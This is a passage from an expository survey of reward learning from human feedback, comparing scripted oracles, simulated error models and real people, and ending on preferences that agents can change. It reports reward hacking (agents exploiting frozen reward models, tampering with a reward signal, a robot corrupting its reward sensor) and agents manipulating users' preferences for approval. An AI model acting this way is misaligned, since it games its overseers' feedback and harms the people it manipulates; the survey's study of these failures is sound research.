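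To find out why, the researchers plotted each model's learned reward against the game's own score. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors marked down clips in which the character died, a penalty the score doesn't include, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent sometimes gained learned reward by dropping the ball, because the restart gave it an easy hit. The short clips may have contributed, since the contractors had to judge only what they saw, and 1.7 seconds of play is more likely to show a hit than a point.

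The contractors also made labelling mistakes in 5–10% of cases. When Ibarz and colleagues made a scripted teacher err at these rates, performance fell much only in Montezuma's Revenge, so random mistakes probably don't explain the results in Pong and Breakout. But doubling the number of human answers improved the Pong agent considerably, so part of its problem was a shortage of data.

Contractors sometimes seem to have tried to help the agent by preferring clips in which it appeared to be exploring in particular directions. This feedback created "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour, although similar hints from contractors had produced good results in Ant and Enduro. A scripted teacher gives no such hints, so a test that uses one cannot show whether they help or mislead a method.

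Calling the contractors wrong relies on the authority assumption. In an Atari experiment, the score is the goal because the researchers chose it, although many players would agree that dying is bad. If an office manager gave low ratings to behaviour that the designers' reward function ignored, the reward function would more likely be at fault than the manager.

Ibarz and colleagues also found a problem with asking early and then stopping for good, the best strategy in Krueger and colleagues' bandit problem. They took reward models from successful runs, froze them, and used them to train new agents from scratch. In three games the new agents learned to exploit errors in the model, so the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed. They saw persistent exploitation only when new feedback had stopped. Old answers stay useful in a bandit problem because the options are fixed, but an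 agent that learns new behaviour reaches situations that nobody has judged.

### Whether the teacher changes the ranking

A benchmark for comparing algorithms only has to rank them correctly. In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) trained three kinds of reward model on labels from a scripted teacher and from people. The simplest learns a Markov reward and has no memory. The second, based on work by Early and colleagues, remembers earlier steps. The third, Preference Transformer, also remembers them and learns how much weight to give each step, because striking moments tend to dominate people's judgements.

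The table gives average scores over four datasets for each type of task. In the maze and walking tasks, 0 means random behaviour and 100 means expert behaviour. The robot-arm figures are success rates in per cent.

| Task | Teacher | Markov reward | Reward with memory | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Script | 26 | 39 | 50 |
| Maze | People | 20 | 24 | 49 |
| Walking | Script | 80 | 86 | 80 |
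| Walking | People | 62 | 71 | 84 |
| Robot arm | Script | 77 | 73 | 78 |
| Robot arm | People | 73 | 69 | 75 |

On the walking tasks, the model with memory ranks first with feedback from the script, but Preference Transformer ranks first with feedback from people. The Markov model ties with Preference Transformer under the script but trails it by more than 20 points with people. The script adds up the rewards from each step with equal weight, which matches the Markov model's assumption about how people judge. A scripted test can therefore overstate how well a method works with people if the method shares the script's assumptions.

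The change in first place is less certain than the table suggests. It comes from one walking dataset, where both leading methods' scores had standard deviations of about 30 to 40 points across runs. On the other three walking datasets, Preference Transformer leads with either teacher, by 94 to 85 with the script and 89 to 82 with people. The averages also hide large changes on individual datasets. Replacing the script with people raised Preference Transformer's score from 23.1 to 42.4 on one large-maze dataset and lowered it from 44.5 to 19.6 on another.

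Kim and colleagues also measured how often people and the script gave the same label, and called the disagreement "quite high across all tasks". In one pair of maze clips, the script picked the robot that was closer to the goal, even though that robot had flipped over, and the person picked the other. The people were the researchers themselves, who knew the tasks well, so unfamiliarity with the tasks is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Yet Preference Transformer's average maze score was almost the same whether it was trained on the people's labels or the script's. Low agreement on labels therefore does not necessarily mean that the trained agents will perform differently.

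An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, compared their own method, which learns behaviour directly from comparisons, with two versions of Preference Transformer. Their method had the best average whether the labels came from a script or from people. The weaker version of Preference Transformer did much worse with the script's labels than with people's, and the researchers concluded that the two sources should not be treated as interchangeable.

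Their results also show how much these scores vary for reasons other than the choice of teacher. On hopper-medium-replay, a dataset in which a one-legged robot learns to hop, Kim and colleagues reported 84.5 for Preference Transformer with human labels. An and colleagues reran the method with the same published labels and got 59.7. The 25-point difference is larger than most of those produced by changing the teacher.

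Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had trouble with the same dataset in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their method needs only about ten labelled pairs of clips. It uses a network trained on videos of human activity to match unlabelled clips with labelled ones, and copies the preferences across to thousands of new pairs. They used a scripted teacher for every simulated task except hopper-medium-replay, where they switched to human labels because scripted ones "remain ineffective across baselines even when provided in large quantities".

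Kim and colleagues had found the opposite on that dataset. Their three models scored 63, 72 and 94 with the script, and 12, 58 and 85 with people. Which teacher is better seems to depend on details of the training. Switching teachers when one fails is a sensible way to get a working agent, but it removes a case from the benchmark where the oracle and people lead to different results.

Luu and colleagues also tested their method on a real robot arm, with a person supplying five labels for lifting a banana and ten for opening a drawer. It lifted the banana in eight of ten attempts and opened the drawer in seven of ten, while an agent trained on the same labels without the copied ones succeeded in five of ten on each task. The method had also beaten training without copied labels on simulated robot-arm tasks with scripted labels, by 67.6% to 31.0%. It therefore did better both with a script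 in simulation and with a person and a real robot, although ten attempts per task is a small sample.

### Learning about danger from people

These experiments measure how well an agent learns a task, but for safety it also matters how much harm the agent does while learning. ReQueST, which Reddy and colleagues introduced in 2019, is meant to let an agent learn about dangers without encountering them. The agent first learns a simulator of its environment from recorded behaviour. It then uses the simulator to generate hypothetical situations, including disasters, for a user to judge. The agent acts in the real environment only after a reward model has learned from these judgments.

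Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on a two-dimensional navigation task and a car-racing game, with a program that had access to the true reward standing in for the user. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced that program with people and moved to a three-dimensional world that the agent sees in first person. The task was to collect three apples without falling off the edge of an arena. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide recordings. People spent another ten hours watching imagined clips and drawing a curve to show how good each moment was.

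ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than a standard reinforcement learning agent. The standard agent received the true reward, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay on. The contractors caused all of ReQueST's training falls while they were exploring. But ReQueST collected only two of the three apples on average, while the standard agent collected all three.

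In another version of the world, the distance between two red blocks determined the standard agent's reward. The agent learned to push the blocks apart and collected hardly any apples. ReQueST was the only method that could do the task, because its reward came from human judgements of imagined clips, including low marks for going near the blocks. Most oracle benchmarks rule out this kind of tampering, since the agent cannot alter the oracle's answer.

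Rahtz and colleagues showed that ReQueST can work with people, but they mainly compared it with a different algorithm. Measuring what was lost by replacing the simulated user with people would require running ReQueST with an oracle in the same world. Rahtz and colleagues also tried the simpler labels from the original study, which mark a moment as good, unsafe or neutral, but the agent barely managed to collect one apple. Only about 10 of the first 500 imagined clips showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had very few examples of success.

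The researchers also had to correct the curves. The contractors followed their instructions to draw higher values as the agent approached an apple, but an agent that maximized those curves would walk up to an apple and stay there instead of eating it. The researchers therefore added a programmed bonus of 100 for eating the apple.

A benchmark that penalizes only queries would also leave out most of the human effort. The ten hours of judging were 6% of the total, and the rest went into exploration. Questions can also burden people in ways designers do not anticipate. During one round of feedback, delays in the interface gave the contractors mild motion sickness.

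### Language models in the role of the user

Many benchmarks for language-model agents involve a conversation with a user, usually played by another language model. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. The people and the simulators worked through the same 165 tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2. Each participant played a customer whose wishes were given in written instructions.

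The researchers combined six scores into a User-Sim Index that runs from 0 to 100. Four of the scores compare how people and simulators behave, using features such as the share of short messages. If a feature has the value $M$ for a simulator and $H$ for people, the match is

$$\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100$$

For example, 29% of people's messages were short, compared with only 1% of GPT-4o's, which gives a match of about 7. The fifth score groups tasks by difficulty and compares how often the agent succeeds with the simulator and with people. The sixth compares the simulator's ratings of the conversations with people's ratings. Comparing separate groups of people with one another gives a realistic ceiling of 92.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

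| Component | People compared with other people | DeepSeek-V3.1 compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information given | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings of the conversation | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| **Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** |

Communication style accounts for about two-fifths of the gap, and the agent's success rate for less than a twentieth. The index is therefore a poor guide to how much a benchmark's results would change with real users, because a simulator can be much too polite and still produce a realistic success rate.

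The agent did succeed more often with most general-purpose simulators than with people, though, completing up to 77.8% of tasks compared with 63.6%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to simulators that volunteer details, cooperate when the agent makes mistakes and rarely show frustration. Volunteered details matter for tests of minimal oversight, because an agent doesn't need to ask for an order number that the user has already supplied. Making a simulator more realistic is also difficult. GPT-5-mini's index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on 50 tasks when the researchers gave it a prompt based on their findings.

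The study leaves open whether simulators change the ranking of agents. The researchers repeated the evaluation with a second agent, Gemini-3.1-Pro, but they did so to check the ranking of the simulators, which stayed largely the same. A simulator that raised every agent's success rate equally would not change the agents' ranking. But an agent that is good at drawing out missing details could lose its advantage if simulated users leave nothing out. Zhou and colleagues recommend repeating a smaller set of tasks with people and reporting whether the order of the agents holds.

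Nearly all of their participants came from one mostly English-speaking American population. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) examined demographic differences on the shop tasks in a study run in four countries, and concluded that simulated users are unreliable proxies for human ones. A simulator could match the average customer well but match a particular group poorly.

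Zhou and colleagues also compared people's judgements with τ-bench's automatic score, which serves as the true reward. The score is 1 if the final database matches the expected one and 0 otherwise. People considered 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0 to be successes, and 33% of those that scored 1 to be failures or only partial successes. Some participants may have missed an agent's mistakes, and later audits found faults in the benchmark's tasks and scoring. Even so, this much disagreement is a serious problem for the authority assumption, because an agent trained to raise the automatic score would often pursue outcomes its customers did not consider successful.

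### Training people to fit the model

Researchers can also narrow the gap by making people answer more like the oracle. Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). A preference model is an algorithm's assumption about how people choose between clips, given their reward function. The usual model assumes that people tend to choose the clip with the larger total reward, while another assumes that they tend to choose the clip that departs less from the best possible behaviour.

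Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested three ways to bring people's answers closer to a chosen rule. They showed people the quantities the rule uses, trained them to apply it, and reworded the question. The aim was to change how people express their reward function without changing the function itself. All three methods had significant effects.

The first experiments already had a milder version of this. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge only events they saw in the clip and not to worry about how the agent had got into its situation. This instruction pushes people towards the total-reward rule. Suppose one clip shows the office robot carrying the manager's phone towards a bin and ends before the phone drops. In another clip, the robot bumps into a chair. Most managers would prefer the second clip, because they can see what is about to happen in the first. But the first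 clip is better by the total-reward rule, because nothing bad has happened in it yet.

A manager trained in the rule would choose the first clip, and the algorithm would interpret that answer correctly. The algorithm could still learn that throwing away phones is bad if it later showed a clip of the phone landing in the bin. But an agent that asks as rarely as possible might never show that clip, and so miss the warning that the untrained manager's answer would have contained.

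Training people in this way corrects the measurement if they already have a reward function and were only reporting it by a different rule. If they had no settled preference, the training may help create one. Researchers could distinguish these cases by training two similar groups in different rules and fitting each group's answers with the model that matches its rule. If both groups produced the same reward function, the training would probably have changed only how people reported their preferences, but if the functions differed, at least one group's training would have changed the preferences themselves.

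Even a successful repair works only for people who have had the training. Paid annotators can take a course before they start work, but a manager who gets a question from a robot during the workday probably has not taken one.

### Goals that people were given

In most of these experiments, the researchers gave people the goal. The instructions for Ant put standing upright first, then height, then speed as a tiebreaker. Kim and colleagues wrote similar priorities for their tasks, and Zhou and colleagues gave each customer a set of wishes. Christiano and colleagues also adapted the true reward to their human teachers. They removed the robot tasks' standard penalty for large torques, or twisting forces, in the joints because people cannot see torque in a video.

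The comparisons therefore mainly test the accuracy assumption. They measure how well people report a goal they have recently read, usually over a few hours. They don't cover a manager who has no view about a stack of papers, or who changes their mind next month.

This limit is hard to avoid, because researchers can compare people with an oracle only where someone has written down a true reward. For other goals they have to judge the results by eye. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 answers in less than an hour, and Kim and colleagues taught it double backflips with 300. Neither team had a reward function for the trick. People can therefore teach a goal that nobody has programmed, but a backflip is an unusually definite goal, and in both cases the researchers gave the feedback themselves.

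People can also judge the finished agents. Kim and colleagues compared anonymous pairs of maze runs and preferred those of Preference Transformer, in agreement with the task scores. Zhou and colleagues' participants often disagreed with the automatic score. Kim and colleagues judged whether a robot reached a goal they had chosen, while the participants in τ-bench judged how well an agent had served them.

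## Oracles with simulated human errors

Many researchers compromise between an oracle and real people by keeping the true reward function and adding errors to the oracle's answers. The agent learns from this flawed feedback, but the researchers still grade it by the reward function they wrote.

### The B-Pref teachers

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) took this approach when they built *B-Pref*, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, because they considered perfect answers unrealistic and human answers too slow for comparing many algorithms. Researchers still use their design. For example, *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts it to ratings of single clips instead of comparisons between clips.

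Each B-Pref teacher is a scripted teacher, and the probability that it prefers clip $i$ to clip $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{\beta V_i}}{e^{\beta V_i} + e^{\beta V_j}}, \qquad V_i = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t^i$$

Here $r_t^i$ is the true reward at step $t$ of clip $i$, and $H$ is the number of steps. A larger $\beta$ makes the teacher more likely to pick the clip with the higher value, and a $\gamma$ below 1 gives earlier steps less weight. The oracle has an infinite $\beta$ and a $\gamma$ of 1, so it always picks the clip with the larger total reward. Each of the other teachers differs from the oracle in one way.

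| Teacher | Change from the oracle |
|---|---|
| Weighted random choice | $\beta = 1$, so the better clip is only more likely to win |
| Short memory | $\gamma = 0.9$, so the end of the clip counts most |
| Mistakes | Reverses the correct answer 10% of the time |
| Skipped questions | Gives no answer if both totals fall below a threshold |
| Ties | Calls the clips equal if their totals differ by less than a threshold |

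Both thresholds are a tenth of the agent's current average return over the length of a clip, so they rise as the agent improves. The teacher with a short memory gives about 65% of the weight to the last ten steps of a 50-step clip.

The weighted random teacher's error rate depends on the scale of the rewards. With $\beta$ set to 1, if two clips differ by 0.5 in total reward, it picks the worse one 38% of the time. If the designers multiply every reward by ten, it picks the worse one less than 1% of the time, although the best behaviour is the same. A person's preferences don't determine this scale, so setting $\beta$ to 1 does not represent any particular degree of human carelessness.

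Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, measured how each teacher affects an agent's performance. The table gives their results for PEBBLE, a widely used preference-learning algorithm. Each figure is the agent's true reward, averaged over training, as a percentage of the reward earned by an agent trained directly on the true reward.

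| Teacher | Walker, 1,000 answers | Quadruped, 2,000 answers | Button Press, 20,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 85 | 94 | 72 |
| Weighted random choice | 81 | 56 | 72 |
| Short memory | 79 | 93 | 68 |
| Mistakes | 76 | 55 | 57 |
| Skipped questions | 85 | 100 | 75 |
| Ties | 88 | 110 | 77 |

Reversing one answer in ten lowered scores by 9 to 39 points, while simulating a short memory lowered them by at most 6. Skipped questions and ties did not lower scores, and on Quadruped they seemed to raise them, as Lee and colleagues had also found. A likely reason is that the oracle must otherwise pick a winner when two clips are almost equally good, so the reward model treats a trivial difference as a clear one. The figures are averages of ten runs that varied widely, so small differences are weak evidence.

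Lee and colleagues also found that agents learned more from queries about the pairs they were most uncertain about, even though more of the answers were ties. These simulated ties are accurate because the program has calculated both totals, whereas a person might guess when a pair is that close.

### Fewer questions, costlier mistakes

Simulated errors can reveal weaknesses that don't appear with a perfect oracle. SURF extends PEBBLE and needs fewer answers because it uses its own reward model to label extra clips. Metcalf and colleagues tested both on Walker. With 50 oracle answers, SURF scored 47% and PEBBLE 21%. With 500, SURF scored 78% and PEBBLE 74%.

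In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) gave PEBBLE and SURF 500 or 1,000 answers on the same task, some of them wrong. Averaged over five error rates, PEBBLE scored 692 and SURF 211. They concluded that trying to use feedback efficiently leads to relying too much on its quality. An oracle benchmark that penalizes queries would therefore have favoured SURF, the algorithm that performs worse when answers contain mistakes.

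Their own algorithm, RIME, tries to filter out wrong answers. It compares each answer with the reward model's current prediction, ignores unlikely answers, and reverses those with a predicted probability below one in a thousand. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so isolated mistakes differ from the model's predictions. With 500 answers on Walker, RIME scored 909 when 10% were wrong and 493 when 30% were wrong. Doubling the number of answers at the 30% error rate raised the score to 741, which recovered more than half of the loss.

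Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no knowledge of robotics to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. The students disagreed with an expert's hand-written reward nearly 40% of the time, yet RIME learned consecutive backflips from 100 of their answers. Randomly reversing the same share of answers would probably have done much more damage. The students' errors may have followed a less harmful pattern, or some of the disagreements may not have been errors, since people can reasonably judge a backflip in different ways. The researchers say the gap between B-Pref's errors and real human errors needs further study.

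### Errors that follow a pattern

B-Pref's mistakes are equally likely on every question. In Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, the chance of a reversed answer instead depends on what the clips contain. If an oracle prefers clip 1 with probability $T_o(1 \succ 2)$, the flawed teacher prefers it with probability

$$T_n(1 \succ 2) = T_o(1 \succ 2)\,[1 - N(1,2)] + T_o(2 \succ 1)\,N(1,2)$$

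where $N(1,2)$ is the chance of a reversal for that pair. A constant $N$ gives uniform errors. Li and colleagues tried several alternatives, including more errors when two clips look alike, when the robot's joints move with very different force, or when the learner's reward model predicts nearly equal totals. The table shows RIME's final scores with 30% of answers wrong.

| Task | Uniform errors | Similar clips | Different joint forces | Nearly equal predicted totals |
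|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 363 | 517 | 625 | 498 |
| HalfCheetah | 473 | 381 | 440 | 182 |
| Quadruped | 313 | 214 | 216 | 195 |

Patterned errors lowered scores more than uniform errors did on two of the three tasks, and less on Walker. Across all tasks, eight patterns and four error rates, they gave a lower average score in 65 of 96 comparisons. This count may exaggerate the effect, because each score averages only five runs and the researchers tuned one of the patterns separately for each task and error rate.

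RIME can miss systematic errors because it flags answers that disagree with its reward model. If people make the same mistake whenever a certain feature appears, the reward model can learn the mistake as part of the goal. The wrong answers then match its predictions and pass the filter, while correct answers may be flagged as errors. Errors in close calls are also hard to detect when the model gives each clip a probability near one half, because neither answer disagrees much with that prediction.

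A filter can lower scores. On HalfCheetah with 40% uniform errors, RIME, which has a filter, scored 309, and PEBBLE, which has none, scored 234. When the same share of errors fell on pairs with nearly equal predicted total rewards, RIME scored 2 and PEBBLE scored 188. This is a harsh test because the errors follow the learner's uncertainty as it changes during training. A person's errors would follow it only if the person and the reward model found the same pairs difficult.

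Some error patterns do less harm than uniform errors. Li and colleagues used a small vision-language model as the teacher for CartPole, a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart. The model answered wrongly 45.8% of the time, but mostly about images in which the pole leaned at nearly the same angle. The agent scored -201, compared with -2,237 under uniform errors at the same rate. In Wu's experiment with language-model labels, by contrast, errors in close calls did the most damage. The effect of an error pattern therefore depends on whether the task requires fine distinctions.

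The researchers also tried ignoring the answers most likely to be wrong. This consistently did better than RIME in a Walker test with errors on similar clips, but they had to tell the algorithm what kind of error the teacher made and how often. With a real manager, that information would have to come from somewhere other than the answers.

### Random and systematic error in the office example

The office robot shows why the error rate alone is not enough to decide how often to ask. Suppose the robot asks $k$ times before it starts on the ten desks, and the answer it follows is wrong with probability $e$. A correct answer is still worth 70 on average. A wrong answer either forfeits the 100 for clearing the stacks or destroys papers worth 200, so it lowers the average by 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 200 = 130. The robot's average score is

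$$70 - 130e - k$$

If each answer is wrong with probability 0.2, asking once averages 43. When the errors are independent, a majority of three answers is wrong only if at least two are wrong, which has probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104. Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance that the robot's wording is misleading, and that misleading wording causes the manager to answer wrongly every time. Repeating the question in the same words then leaves $e$ at 0.2.

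| Questions | Majority wrong, independent errors | Average, independent errors | Average, same wording misleads every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 43 | 43 |
| 3 | 10.4% | 53.5 | 41 |
| 5 | 5.8% | 57.5 | 39 |
| 7 | 3.3% | 58.7 | 37 |
| 9 | 2.0% | 58.5 | 35 |

A robot tuned on random errors would ask seven times, while a robot facing a misleadingly worded question should ask once. A single answer is wrong equally often in both cases, so a designer cannot tell from that error rate alone how many times the robot should ask.

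Agreement between answers can also mislead the robot. With independent errors, three answers agree 52% of the time, and a unanimous answer is wrong only 1.5% of the time. With the misleading wording, the answers always agree and are wrong 20% of the time. A robot trained on B-Pref's mistakes would learn to trust unanimous answers, which are less reliable when the errors have a common cause.

Some systematic errors do little harm because they don't change which option is rated best. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that language reward models trained on systematically shifted ratings performed almost as well as those trained on the original ones. Random errors lowered performance gradually, and the models remained competitive when 25% of labels were corrupted. A systematic shift could still mislead the office robot, which needs more than a ranking.

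### Corrupted reward channels

How much can an agent learn if it doesn't know what kind of error affects its feedback? Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, answered this for an agent that observes a reward in each state, or situation. If the true reward of state $s$ is $\dot{R}(s)$, the agent observes

$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s))$$

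where the corruption function $C_s$ can differ from state to state. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any agent is at least half the largest possible regret. For each possible world there is another in which every true reward $\dot{R}(s)$ becomes $1 - \dot{R}(s)$ but the corruption keeps the observed rewards the same. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and the more true reward it gets in one, the less it gets in the other. Armstrong and Mindermann obtained the same bound for an agent that learns from a person's behaviour.

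Limiting how many states can be corrupt does not ensure that an agent performs well. Everitt and colleagues considered environments with no traps and plenty of reward, where only a few states could be corrupt. They examined an agent that maximizes the observed reward and a more careful one that treats it only as evidence about the true reward. Both can still do almost as badly as possible. For example, if at most two of ten states are corrupt and the maximum reward is 1, the long-run regret can reach 0.9 per step. The agent learns about a state's reward only while in that state, so it has no independent evidence against an inflated reading.

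Richer data can solve this problem, for example by letting the robot ask about the shower while standing in the kitchen. If at most $q$ places corrupt the feedback, the agent can learn the true reward of any state it can check from a place known to be safe or from more than $2q$ places. With more than $2q$ places, at most $q$ readings are wrong, so the majority is always correct. Everitt and colleagues proved that the careful agent's average regret per step then falls to zero in the long run.

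The office robot could apply the same idea to wording. If it asks its question in three different wordings and knows that at most one of them can mislead the manager, the majority answer is always right and the robot averages 67. If it asks three times in the same words, it averages only 41.

The proof requires all uncorrupted readings to agree on one true reward. It also assumes that the corruption depends on where the agent is when it asks, which fits a faulty sensor better than a biased person. A manager who overvalues tidy desks may give the same wrong answer in every room and to every wording of the question. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that irrational people and mistaken evaluations probably require other assumptions. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, majorities made opposite choices depending on which of two accurate descriptions they read. Adding a third description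 could produce a majority answer, but it would not show that the minority answer was an error.

When an agent cannot cross-check its feedback, it can limit the damage from false rewards by choosing at random among options that look good enough, a method called quantilisation. In a small gridworld, one corrupt tile falsely showed a reward of 1 and four others had a true reward of 0.9. A standard learning agent spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile and averaged a true reward of 0.01, while a quantilising agent averaged 0.77. This method works only if good options greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

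### The true reward inside every teacher

Tests with simulated errors can show how much error an algorithm tolerates when the target is fixed. The results for SURF and RIME also show that a method can look better or worse depending on which errors are simulated.

These tests cannot show what an agent does when there is no fixed target, because every teacher, even one that seems undecided, calculates its answers from a true reward. Lee and colleagues describe skipped pairs as "incomparable", but the program skips them because both totals are low, and it could still calculate which is higher. The teacher that reports ties would choose a winner if one clip became slightly better, whereas a manager who cannot compare two options would still be unable to choose after a slight improvement to one.

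Researchers could easily program a teacher with circular preferences, or one whose answers depend on wording, but scoring the agent would be difficult. Lee and colleagues score an agent by dividing the true reward it earns by the true reward earned by an agent trained directly on that reward. Neither number exists for a teacher with circular preferences. If the designers keep a true reward for scoring and let the wording change only the teacher's answers, they have already decided that the effect of wording is an error.

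Suppose the manager has no wish about the stacks and answers yes or no at random. The robot assumes that the manager has a fixed wish and answers wrongly 20% of the time, so it asks seven times. There is a 45% chance that at least five of the seven answers will agree. When they do, the robot calculates that those answers alone favour one wish over the other by at least 64 to 1, although the manager has neither. Testing the robot with the B-Pref teachers would not expose this fault, because each of them has a true reward for the robot to find.

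## Preferences that change, and that the agent can change

Every simulated teacher keeps the same true reward from the first query to the last. A real manager who wanted papers kept in winter may prefer bare desks by spring, and the robot's own work may be part of the reason. The laboratory experiments suggest that choosing can itself shift a preference slightly, but an agent that works beside someone for months has many other ways to change it.

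Suppose the manager wants all ten stacks kept, so clearing one is worth -20. But the manager gets used to things quickly, and after seeing one bare desk would be glad to have the others cleared, at +10 each. The robot earns 0 if it leaves every stack alone. If it clears them all, it earns -20 + 9 × 10 = 70 when each reward is based on what the manager wants at the time, and -200 when every reward is based on what the manager wanted originally. A truthful oracle doesn't protect the papers. The robot can ask at the first desk, learn that the manager wants the stack kept, and clear it anyway, because losing 20 there lets it earn 90 from the other nine.

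The stability assumption excludes this case. Without it, the authority assumption is also harder to apply, because the manager has given two sincere answers at different times and the designers must decide which one counts.

### A model in which rewards can change

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, in which an agent's actions move it between situations and one reward function scores every step. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extended this to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, which they write as

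$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

Here $S$ is the set of situations and $A$ the set of actions. $\Theta$ is the set of states of mind the person could be in, and each state of mind $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The transition rule $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each next situation and next state of mind, so an action can change the person as well as the world.

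A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It is optimal for $\theta$ if it earns the highest expected total reward when $R_\theta$ scores every step. The process is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal for every $\theta$ the person could reach.

In the main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to his usual self. The usual Bob scores conspiracy content at -100 and its absence at +10. Bob the conspiracy theorist scores the content at +100 and its absence at -100. The table gives the totals over ten steps, starting with the usual Bob.

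| Who scores each step | Never show the content | Always show it |
|---|---|---|
| The usual Bob | 100 | -1,000 |
| Bob the conspiracy theorist | -1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bob as he is at that step | 100 | 800 |

An agent that maximizes Bob's current approval accepts -100 once and then collects +100 on every later step. Over $H$ steps this comes to $100(H-2)$, compared with $10H$ for leaving him alone. With two steps the totals are 0 and 20, and with three they are 100 and 30, so converting Bob gives the higher total at any horizon above two steps. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems using reinforcement learning to maximize clicks pursue roughly this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

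They also proved a more general result for a person who can change once and cannot change back. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than the best available without it, an agent that maximizes current approval will cause the change whenever its horizon is long enough.

If Bob starts as his usual self, scoring every step by his initial preferences removes the agent's incentive to turn him into a conspiracy theorist. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the agent keeps showing him conspiracy theories and converts him again if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob for his preferences again every month would not necessarily help, because he will ask to stay a conspiracy theorist as long as the agent keeps him one.

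Initial preferences can even give an agent a reason to change someone. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he became one. An agent that serves the original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he then values each step at -10.

### Eight standards for judging the agent

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to decide whose preferences should count.

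| Standard | Whose preferences score the agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, so influence can pay in a single step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks in a bad start, and pushes the poet into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the agent | Gives up on improving that course, and still pushes the poet |
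| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the agent may not alter how they develop | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, with no regard for later steps | Rewards clickbait and weakens the agent at long tasks |
| Privileged reward | Those of one state of mind that the designers consider correct | Designers must choose it, and serving it can still change the person |
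| ParetoUD | Those of every state of mind the person could reach | Often allows only inaction |

The final-reward standard is the most familiar. Carroll and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF resembles it, because annotators judge a response after reading it, when its flattery or confident tone may already have affected them. One reasonable argument for the standard is that people often understand what they wanted only in hindsight, but an agent can also influence that later judgment.

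ParetoUD, the researchers' own proposal, first requires a policy to be unambiguously desirable (the "UD"), meaning that every reward function the person could reach rates it at least as highly as having no agent. Among the policies that pass, the agent must choose one for which no other passing policy is better under one reward function without being worse under another. This allows a tutor or therapist to change someone in ways that all their possible selves would welcome. But the usual Bob objects to any exposure to conspiracy theories, so the only policy that passes in his case is doing nothing.

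A better formula would not solve this problem, because the rewards and transitions can omit what makes influence acceptable. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana scores a nudge at -100. Once energized, she scores it at +100, even for times when she is tired. Bob's case has the same numbers, so any rule that uses only the rewards and transitions must treat the two cases alike. Yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone.

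Designers could include the person's state of mind in the situation, just as they can include a question's wording. Carroll and colleagues proved that an ordinary Markov decision process can represent any of these standards that scores a whole history, provided the process's state contains that history. A true-reward oracle could then report that score. But the designers would have to choose a standard before building the oracle, and agents tested against it would be judged by that standard.

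### People who are still learning what they want

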